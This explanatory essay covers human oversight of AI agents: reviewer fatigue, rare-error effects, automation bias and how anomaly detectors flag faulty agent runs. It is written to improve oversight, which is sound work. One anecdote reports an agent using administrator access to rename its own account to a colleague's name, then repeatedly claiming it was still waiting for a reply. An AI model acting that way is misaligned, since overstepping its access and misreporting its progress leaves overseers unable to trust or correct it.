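# Review interfaces that reduce human oversight fatigue: highlighting anomalies and comparing runs to known-good baselines

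## What reviewers of AI output do, and the case for directing their attention

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an automated system, checking what it produces, and stepping in or overruling it when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and companies that use AI systems rely heavily on it. Most of the work is reading output that turns out to be fine, and many people expect reviewers' attention to suffer as a result. Designers of review interfaces (the screens on which people do this reading) have proposed some remedies. The screen can mark the parts of the AI's work that look wrong, show the work beside earlier work that someone has already judged correct, or leave out approval requests that no careful reader would refuse.

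### Agents, runs and traces

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a command line. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer Anthropic, similarly defines agents as AI systems with tools that let them take actions. Unlike a chatbot, whose answer a person reads before anything happens, an agent may already have changed a database or sent an email by the time a reviewer has anything to read.

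Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. When an invoice arrives, the agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, looks up the matching purchase order, checks that the goods came in, and instructs the bank to pay. Each pass through these steps is a run. The agent completes 1,000 runs a week, and 10 of them are faulty. For example, it might pay the same invoice twice or send the money to an account number that a fraudster has altered. The company's one reviewer has time to read about 60 runs closely.

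The reviewer reads the trace, a step-by-step record of the agent's actions, what each tool returned, and the agent's stated reasons during a run. Usage varies slightly. OpenAI's product documentation page *Tracing* applies the word to the steps within a single turn of a longer session, with the inputs, outputs, duration and status of each. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses "trajectory" for the whole sequence from the first step to the last.

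Wang and colleagues recount a run that shows what a trace can contain. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still under the wrong name. Only two of the log's 201 events changed anything outside the agent: the renaming and the misdirected message. A reviewer who read only the last page would see just that the agent was waiting for a reply.

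Traces are tiring to read because they mix so many kinds of material. Mitchell and colleagues list what an overseer has to follow: the agent's reasoning in ordinary language, its choice of tools and their inputs, its plans, its exchanges with other software modules, and the content it produces. These parts are not equally trustworthy, because the stated reasoning is the agent's own account and can misrepresent what drove its actions. Still, traces often contain evidence of a fault. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained something that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, long before its effects showed.

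### Three review tasks

A person can examine an agent's work before an action, after a run, or across many runs, and the job differs in each case.

Reviewers usually use an approval prompt to allow or refuse an action before it happens. In the invoice case, the prompt might show the supplier, the amount and the account, with one button to pay and one to refuse. Only this kind of review can stop a bad payment from going out. However, reviewers have the least information at this point because the run is not over, and the agent does nothing until someone answers.

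A reviewer who checks a finished run has the whole trace and the result, which is more evidence than at the prompt but also far more to read. The money has already been sent by then, so the value of the check depends on whether the company can get it back.

A reviewer who samples many runs is trying to learn how often the agent goes wrong and in what ways, rather than whether any one payment is correct. If the reviewer draws 60 of the 1,000 invoice runs at random each week, the sample contains 0.6 faulty runs on average, and in slightly more than half of all weeks it contains none. This is a poor way to catch bad payments, but over ten weeks the reviewer will see about six faults in 600 runs, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate.

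People who work with agents also do things that none of these tasks covers. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits for the agent in advance, planning the task with it, watching it live, and reviewing its output afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the authors' own company, so the list may not apply to other occupations. Setting limits and planning happen before there is anything to review, so a marked-up trace can help only with watching and reviewing.

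### How companies supervise agents now

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams at length. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question on autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, including 47% who said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agent, 74% relied on people to check its output and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside human checks.

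At one company in the interviews, an agent recommends repairs to a computer system, and engineers approve the repairs before carrying them out. Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge combined it with human review. The model scores its confidence in each response, experts review the low-confidence cases, and at some companies they also check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Some teams therefore already let software decide which items a person sees.

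These are small numbers (74% of 31 is 23 systems), and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. The data end in November 2025, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed.

Anthropic analyzed nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build on its models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, but this is an upper bound because the AI model used to classify the calls sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of tool calls) than on the simplest (87%), which is roughly the opposite of what one would want if more complex tasks were also more dangerous.

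Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Users also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. The default settings may explain some of the pattern, and so may experienced users taking on harder work. When Claude Code does ask for approval, users grant it 93% of the time, by Anthropic's count.

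### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A miss is a real problem that the reviewer lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless item that the reviewer refuses. For software that flags suspicious items, a miss is a real problem it doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a harmless item it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that contain a real problem, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

With a base rate that low, the share of correct verdicts is close to useless as a measure of review. Imagine for a moment that the company could afford to have all 1,000 runs judged, and compare three people:

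| Reviewer | Faulty runs refused (of 10) | Good runs refused (of 990) | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99% |
| Objects reluctantly | 5 | about 6 | about 99% |
| Objects readily | 8 | about 50 | about 95% |

The reviewer who never looks at the runs ranks first. The other two are equally good at telling faulty runs from good ones, but one refuses a run on less suspicion than the other, a difference the last column doesn't show.

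Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgments from uncertain evidence, separates these two things. Write H for the share of faulty runs that a reviewer refuses and F for the share of good runs that the reviewer refuses, and let z turn a share into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

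The first quantity, d′, is sensitivity, the ability to tell good from bad. The second, c, is the criterion, and a higher value means the reviewer is more reluctant to object. Both of the people who look have a d′ of about 2.5, but c is about 1.2 for the reluctant one and 0.4 for the ready one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that separating sensitivity from the criterion is the right way to study people who oversee AI, because different features of the task, the system and the person may affect each quantity.

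*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that a change in presentation can alter a reviewer's verdicts without making the reviewer any better at finding errors. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied only how detailed an account of its own checking each recommendation included, and whether each piece of evidence was labeled with the restaurant's name. The models caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors throughout, though they were always shown the review that exposed the error. As the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations refused by the most susceptible model rose from 58% to 96%. Two of the five models barely changed. The study doesn't establish whether people would react the same way.

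How ready to object should a reviewer be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula, for people who check AI-assisted work. The reviewer should refuse when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a good one, where

$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{faulty})} \times \frac{V_{\text{pass}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{V_{\text{catch}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

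V stands for the value of a correct verdict (passing a good item or catching a faulty one) and C for the cost of a wrong one. For the invoices, the first fraction is 990/10, or 99. If both kinds of mistake mattered equally, a refusal would be justified only by evidence at least 99 times as likely to come from a faulty invoice as from a good one. If the stakes on a faulty payment are fifty times those on a good one, β falls to about 2. A reviewer who almost never objects may therefore be responding sensibly to a batch with very few faults, and a manager who sees only the low refusal rate cannot tell this from inattention. The first fraction drops from 99 to 9 when one run in ten is faulty.

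### The argument for directing attention

In a post on the company's blog, Josh Beck, a security architect at the software company SAS, proposes that a review screen concentrate on "highlighting anomalies, with easy ways to compare to known-good runs". Beck also proposes that a run need only one approval, at its most critical point, instead of repeated clicks. The post offers no measurements, so it is useful only as a statement of the idea.

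Some of the vocabulary needs fixing. An anomaly is a step or a run that departs from what was expected, whether or not it does any harm. A flag is a detector's signal that an item deserves human attention, and a highlight is a visible mark that directs the reviewer to one part of an item. A known-good baseline is one or more runs, judged correct, against which the reviewer compares a new one. With these terms, the argument comes to five premises:

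1. Scrutiny declines over repeated approvals. Someone who has allowed several hundred harmless payments looks less closely at the next. Mitchell and colleagues use the common name for this, "approval fatigue".
2. Problems tend to look unusual. A faulty payment will usually differ from the ordinary ones in something that software can pick up, such as a new bank account, a missing purchase order or an odd number of steps.
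3. Good runs exist that make differences informative. The company can find earlier payments, correct ones, that resemble the new payment closely enough for a difference between them to mean something.
4. Reviewers use marks well and do not neglect what is unmarked. They look where the highlight points, judge what they find there on its merits, and go on reading the rest of the trace.
5. Effort saved on routine approvals goes into the rest. A reviewer who no longer has to click through harmless prompts spends the time and attention on the items that remain.

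The possible gain is large. Sixty runs drawn at random contain 0.6 faulty ones on average, while sixty chosen by a perfect detector contain all ten. How close a real detector gets to ten depends on how often faults look unusual. If they look just like ordinary payments, its sixty runs are no better than a random sixty. The reviewer must also recognise the fault once a faulty run is on screen, which comparisons with good runs and highlights are meant to help with. But a highlight on an odd, harmless invoice date does damage if it draws the reviewer's eye away from an altered account number two lines below.

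Suppose the agent asks for approval before every payment and each answer takes 20 seconds. Answering the prompts then takes someone at the company about five and a half hours a week. Dropping half of them frees a little under three hours, which is enough to read 11 more runs on top of the 60 if a close reading takes 15 minutes. This increases oversight only if the reviewer uses the time to read runs rather than do other work.

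## How scrutiny declines: fatigue, habituation, rare errors and over-trust

The case for directing reviewers' attention begins with the premise that scrutiny declines over repeated approvals. Calling this decline "approval fatigue" groups together several problems with different causes. Suppose the invoice reviewer approves a payment to an altered account number. The reviewer may be tired after nine hours of work, or fresh but 40 minutes into an unbroken stretch of reading. The prompt may have looked the same 300 times that week, so the reviewer no longer takes in what it says. The last fault may have come up two weeks ago, so the reviewer has stopped expecting one. Or the reviewer may trust the agent too much. A break would help a tired reviewer but would do little for one who trusts the agent too much.

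### Tiredness

Tiredness is a general loss of capacity after long work or too little sleep. It affects whatever a person does next, including the first item of a new task, so researchers look for it by testing the same people at different times of day.

In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) asked 20 radiologists and 20 trainees to look for fractures in 60 bone x-rays, half of which showed one. Each person read the set once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen x-ray with a fracture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy fell modestly after the day's work, from 0.885 to 0.852.

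### The vigilance decrement

A vigilance decrement is a decline in detection performance as a person spends longer on a monitoring task, and a well-rested person can show one within half an hour. In the Second World War, British radar observers missed more submarines as a flight went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

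Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test Mackworth devised, in which participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. It made about 1,200 moves in that time, so 1% of them were skips, the same as the share of faulty runs among the invoices.

Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. People who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely. In another version, participants received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Telling people in advance that more signals would come during a dangerous stretch had no effect.

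Hundreds of experiments followed. See, Howe and colleagues (1995) combined 42 of them, covering 138 experimental conditions, in a meta-analysis that *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) discusses at length. For each condition, See and colleagues divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last part of the session by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average result was 0.71, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions.

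Psychologists still disagree about what changes when scrutiny declines. A reviewer who catches fewer faults may have become less sensitive to the difference between good and bad (a lower d′) or more reluctant to object (a higher c). In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory reported that their observers had only become more reluctant, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock task, found a loss of sensitivity. By the late 1970s the evidence favored reluctance as the usual cause, but later work by See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity across a wide range of tasks.

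Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that many laboratory tasks are too easy to show whether observers lose sensitivity or become stricter, because participants make almost no false alarms. An observer might at first raise a false alarm once in 500 harmless items and later, having become stricter, once in 5,000. A session with 100 harmless items will usually contain no false alarms at either stage. The observer's hits fall while the false alarms seem to stay the same, so the calculated d′ wrongly indicates a loss of sensitivity.

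To get around this, they asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For some participants, the stream also included the names of other animals, which are easier to mistake for targets. When they compared responses to only the targets and these similar words, the criterion had shifted but sensitivity hadn't. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artifacts occur but think that denying sensitivity ever declines goes too far.

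Observers often start a session expecting more signals than there are, and report fewer as they learn the true rate. Some of what looks like declining scrutiny may therefore be reviewers learning how rarely the agent makes mistakes.

### Depleted resources or drifting attention

According to some theories, monitoring uses up limited mental resources faster than they recover. If so, hard, fast tasks should produce the steepest decline, and rest should reverse it. According to rival theories, a monotonous task gives the mind too little to do, so attention drifts. In that case, the decline should be worst on the dullest tasks, and making the work more engaging should help, even without rest.

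The evidence is mixed on whether performance declines because demanding work drains a fixed supply of mental resources. Performance falls more steeply when items arrive quickly, and in one experiment people who watched three displays at once began to decline from the first signal. Both findings fit this explanation. But Adams and colleagues found little or no decline when people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, which is hard to explain by depletion.

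Feedback also helps, even without rest. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations (of the individual changes) among people who received no feedback, but by only 0.40 among people who periodically learned how they were doing. The effect of Mackworth's telephone message is consistent with this, as is a re-analysis of a large dataset that Klein and Feltmate cite. Once the researchers allowed for moments when participants failed to respond at all, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity, so people may be looking less often rather than seeing less well.

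I would not expect one theory to win, and neither do Klein and Feltmate.

Scrutiny probably declines from several causes at once, in proportions that depend on the task. In agent review, reviewers should do worst on long, dense traces if their mental resources run down, but on 20-second prompts that are nearly always fine if their attention drifts.

In 1971, Broadbent reviewed the experiments up to then and found that detection declines when signals are brief, but not when they stay available to the observer. This may matter more here than the choice of theory, because an altered account number stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, whereas the skip in Mackworth's clock was over in a second.

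### Rare faults

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, using an artificial version of airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern with driving hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

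This low-prevalence effect, or low-base-rate effect, depends on the mix of items, not on how long someone has been working. Wolfe and colleagues explain it with a model in which a searcher makes two kinds of decision. The searcher decides whether each part of the image they examine looks enough like a target to report, and whether it is worthwhile to keep looking. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one and quit sooner. Eye-tracking supports the claim that they quit sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects per image when targets are rare.

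A stricter criterion can be sensible, as the formula for β in the previous section showed. Quitting early is a bigger problem for review, because a reviewer who closes a trace before reaching the altered account number never sees the evidence. Attention may also drift when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, the low-base-rate effect and the vigilance decrement partly share a cause.

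*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers. However, Gur and colleagues (2003) found no such effect when they varied the share of abnormal chest x-rays between 2% and 28%.

The effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that raised detection was adding short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right. This also raised false alarms. Seeded errors, which are known faults that a company places in the review queue, use a similar idea. This approach doesn't always help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra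 test cases did not improve sensitivity beyond what a second reader achieved.

Software that chooses which runs to review also changes the share of faulty runs that reviewers see. In a random sample of sixty invoice runs, about 1% are faulty, but if a detector places five of the week's ten faulty runs among the sixty, the share rises to 8%. Reviewers who notice the change should search longer and object more readily, even if the screen highlights nothing. The experiments on visual search are only indirect evidence that they do so in practice.

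### Experts reading mammograms

Scrutiny seems likely to decline in breast screening. In England, two specialist readers examine each woman's x-rays, and fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describe the work as skilled, pressured and repetitive. Readers work through batches of 30 to 50 women, sometimes several batches in a row. Both readers normally follow the same order, so if their performance declines during a batch, both will be at their worst on the same women's x-rays. The researchers proposed that one reader go through the batch in reverse order.

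*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of reading order at 46 screening centers, with 360 readers and about 1.19 million women. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to view it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.87% of women when they used the same order and 0.88% when they used opposite orders, a difference well within chance. They also disagreed about equally often in both groups. The batches were short, though, with a median of 35 women, and only 16 of the centers had systems designed to hide the first reader's decision from the second.

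Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the same trial to study longer stretches of work. Using the software's record of when each decision was made, they joined successive batches into one session until a reader went at least 20 minutes without entering a decision. They then tracked performance over as many as 200 women, which took most readers more than two hours. They also counted cancers found through symptoms in the following three years, to estimate how many the readers had missed. The data covered 1,069,566 women, with 8,761 cancers found at screening and 2,046 found later.

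Cancer detection did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The share of women whom readers recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.69% by the hundredth woman and 3.24% by the two-hundredth. The average time per woman dropped from 74 seconds to 55. Most of the avoided recalls would have been false alarms, so overall accuracy improved. In a program that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

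Recalls and reading times fell over the session whichever end of the batch a reader started from. So although this part of the research was observational, differences between the women at the start and end of a session can't explain the decline. Differences between fast and slow readers can't explain it either, because the researchers found the same decline when they compared only sessions above a given minimum length.

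Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the results with Wolfe's model of search. As a session goes on, readers quit searching sooner and demand more evidence before recalling a woman, but they remain about as good at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Because they recall many women with only slight signs of disease at the start, becoming stricter prevents many false alarms and leads to few extra missed cancers. A break partly resets how much evidence they demand, and after at least eight hours away from reading, the recall rate starts at about 5%.

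The working conditions may also explain why these readers differed from Mackworth's participants. A mammogram stays on the screen, readers set their own pace and choose their breaks, and they know a real patient depends on the answer. A study of 22 airport baggage screeners, which the researchers cite, suggests that pace matters. The screeners' performance declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate, but showed little sign of decline at a low or medium rate.

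The lack of a statistically significant fall in cancer detection does not rule out a fall. For every five additional women in a session, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, this compounds to odds about 8% lower, with an interval from 21% lower to 3% higher.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found a loss of about that size in Norway, using 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. It estimated that correctly flagged cancers fell 10%, from 4.0 per 1,000 readings at the tenth position in a session to 3.6 at the two-hundredth. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 84.8%, and false alarms also declined. The study counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader had caught it, and it couldn't fully separate the effect of time from the order in which radiologists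 chose to read. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries became stricter, but that this led to more missed cancers in Norway because readers there started from a different criterion. But the English results are also compatible with a loss as large as the Norwegian one.

Results from laboratory sessions were more alarming. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analyzed six experiments in which qualified readers or trainees worked through test sets, merging two similar experiments to leave five sets of data. Below, sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that readers identified, and specificity is the share of normal cases they passed. Changes are in percentage points over one session.

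| Images | Cases per session | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT scans | 100 | −41 | +3 (not significant) |
| Chest x-rays | 100 | −8 | +5 (not significant) |
| Bone x-rays | 60 | −1 (not significant) | +27 |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7 (not significant) | +7 (not significant) |
| Mammograms | 27 | +15 | +8 |

The large drop for CT scans came from an experiment that limited the time per case and fixed the speed at which readers scrolled through the images. Across the experiments, 41% to 76% of the cases were abnormal, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. None of the experiments was designed to measure change over a session, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

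According to the 2014 paper, both the vigilance decrement and the low-base-rate effect should grow stronger as targets become rarer. Real screening should therefore have produced a steeper decline than these test sets, but it did not. This is good evidence against assuming that a laboratory decrement carries over to experts at work. Experts may still lose accuracy over two hours of reading other material. In a training study of breast MRI, *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 scans, perhaps because each scan contains more images than a mammogram. An agent's trace can take far longer to read than a mammogram or an MRI scan.

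### Habituation and repeated alerts

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. It is specific to that signal, so a person who has stopped reading one warning may still respond to a new one. A vigilance decrement, by contrast, affects the whole monitoring task.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied habituation over several weeks in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. In one experiment, they recorded brain activity and eye movements as people viewed computer security warnings on five consecutive workdays. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered overnight. Warnings that changed in appearance held attention better. In a second, three-week experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much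 smaller for people whose warnings varied in appearance. The second result is more useful to designers of approval prompts because it concerns what people did, not only where they looked.

Doctors and nurses face a similar stream of prompts from medical record systems. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians in and around New York who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

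The researchers compared two explanations. If clinicians are overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when alerts are numerous and uninformative. If they habituate, they should accept a new alert often at first, then less and less.

The results supported overload as the explanation. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept about 14%. Each five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% reduction. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Of the six new reminders the researchers tracked, only the one for seasonal flu shots showed an early peak followed by a drop.

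Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. These clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year, so they may have grown used to the format before the new ones arrived. An earlier study of alerts that invited doctors to enroll patients in a clinical trial did find that the response rate fell, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues also compared different clinicians, so those with more reminders may have differed in other ways. They also could not tell which dismissals were mistakes, and a doctor who dismisses the same irrelevant drug alert for the tenth time is probably right.

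Badly timed alerts add to the problem. Staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. An agent's approval prompt can interrupt other work in the same way.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Complacency is closely related and occurs when people monitor a system less carefully than they should because it usually works. Both can affect a rested reviewer at the start of a session, who can approve the first item without checking it properly because the system has a good record.

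In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the system fails to report and to follow its wrong advice. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent it. In one experiment they discuss, people using automation with constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability alternated between higher and lower. When watching the automation was their only task, people caught the failures easily.

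In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how wrong advice affected 27 radiologists. The radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and saw a suggested rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the following 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced dropped from 82% to 46%. The effect may be smaller in practice, since no patient was at risk in the experiment and the ratings involve fine distinctions on which radiologists often differ.

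Reviewers can trust the agent or the detector too much. They may accept the agent's account of why a payment is correct, or assume that a trace is fine because the detector flagged nothing. A better detector could make the second mistake more common.

### What remains of the first premise

There is good evidence that reviewers spend less time on each item as a session goes on. Reading time fell in every radiology experiment that recorded it and in both national screening programs. The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers also get worse at catching faults, and the largest study of experts at work found no clear decline.

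The premise that scrutiny declines is more plausible for approval prompts than for close reading of traces. Prompts look alike, arrive in the middle of other work and seldom matter, much like the alerts that clinicians dismiss. A reviewer who reads finished runs at their own pace is more like a mammogram reader, although traces are longer and few companies train their reviewers as thoroughly as a screening program does. To tell whether a reviewer has become careless, a company has to know how many faults got through. A low refusal rate isn't enough evidence, and neither are faster approvals, because people also speed up as they learn what to look for.

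All of these causes come from research on other kinds of work, so applying them to people who review agents is an inference. Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically. This could reflect habituation, but well-founded trust in the agent would explain it equally well. The table lists the remedy each cause implies.

| Cause | Remedy it predicts | People in whom researchers studied it |
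|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Breaks and shorter working days | Radiologists before and after a day's work |
| Vigilance decrement | Breaks, and feedback during the session | Laboratory volunteers; unclear in mammogram readers |
| Habituation | Prompts that vary in appearance | Computer and phone users |
| Overload from uninformative alerts | Fewer prompts, especially fewer repeats | Primary care clinicians |
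| Low base rate | A higher share of real problems in the queue, with feedback | Laboratory volunteers, radiologists and baggage screeners |
| Automation bias and complacency | Feedback that exposes the system's mistakes | Radiologists with AI suggestions; people monitoring automated equipment |

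## What counts as an anomaly, and how many flags a reviewer can use

If reviewers miss faults because faults are rare, or stop responding because most alerts are useless, software could help by showing them fewer harmless runs. This works only if faulty runs look different from good ones. A run can be unusual in several ways, though, and a detector that catches one kind of anomaly may miss others.

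### Rare, different, forbidden or harmful

A run is rare if it has a feature that few other runs share. Only one run in 52,000 pays the company's yearly insurance premium, yet the amount may match last year's to the cent. A run is different from a reference if it departs from a particular earlier run or group of runs. In January, when many suppliers raise their prices, half of the invoices may differ from December's, so such differences are common. A run is against a rule if the agent does something that someone has forbidden, such as paying more than $10,000 without a second signature. If staff have ignored that rule for years, breaking it is neither rare nor different from earlier runs. A run is harmful if it leaves someone worse off in a way the company would object to.

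A run is an anomaly if it departs from something expected, whether because it is rare, differs from a baseline or breaks a rule. Software can check the company's records for all three, but whether a run is harmful often depends on facts outside those records, such as whether a supplier really changed banks.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Looks unusual | The agent pays a new account that a fraudster put on the invoice | The agent pays a new account because the supplier changed banks |
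| Looks routine | The supplier charges 20% too much, and its prices often move that far | The agent pays the agreed amount to the usual account |

The overcharging supplier is the hard case. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested detectors on simulated purchases by AI agents, using price and payment data from a real system. They work for Gordon AI, which developed the main detectors they tested. They added twenty kinds of fraud, six of which involve a genuine seller who takes more than it should, and allowed the detectors to flag up to 10% of clean sessions.

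The detectors did no better than chance on eight of the twenty kinds of fraud. They flagged only 3% of the sessions in which a seller overcharged by 15% to 70%, because honest prices varied by similar amounts, with almost 15% of honest purchases costing over 15% more than the quoted price. Catching more of the overcharging would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate payments. In another kind of fraud, the seller charged the full price but delivered a cheaper version, and nothing in the simulated records could reveal the switch. Each kind had only about 30 sessions, so the individual rates are rough.

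### How detectors score a single run

The simplest detectors set limits on things that are easy to count. The company might flag any run with more than 30 tool calls, more than 200 supplier records read, or more than $2 spent on the AI model. Such limits can work well. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), human annotators labeled 94% of the 707 runs that went over their step limit as failures.

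But a limit that works for one task may fail for another. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer service agents that stopped before finishing the job and reported no error. They used the same accuracy measure as the fracture study, which here is the probability that a random failed run looks more suspicious than a random successful one. Run length alone scored 0.74 for an airline's agents, which worked longer before stopping, but 0.46 for a retailer's, slightly worse than guessing.

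Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, trained software to identify anomalous runs using 16 features, including tool calls, steps, text length and time. The best version labeled 98% of runs correctly in one system and 95% in another. However, over 60% of the runs were anomalous, and the researchers counted any run that used the same tool twice as an anomaly. A detector that counts steps and tools will do well at finding such repetition, which may be harmless.

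Other detectors learn what normal runs look like. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe one that works as follows:

1. It collects the order in which the agent called its tools in past good runs.
2. It arranges the tools in levels. A tool that the agent calls as a consequence of another goes one level lower, and tools whose order varies between good runs share a level.
3. It splits each run into short chains that lead down through the levels. For a purchasing agent, a chain might go from the category of goods to the budget to the form for submitting the request.
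4. A language model summarizes the conditions under which each chain occurs, such as which budgets lead to which form.
5. When a new run arrives, the detector flags any chain it has never seen. If all the chains are familiar, a language model checks whether their conditions hold.

The last step is meant to catch runs that follow a familiar order but have the wrong content. In a hospital example, an agent might follow the usual steps but send a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist. The detector caught 148 of 150 such runs in that setting, while the same language model without the learned structure caught 113.

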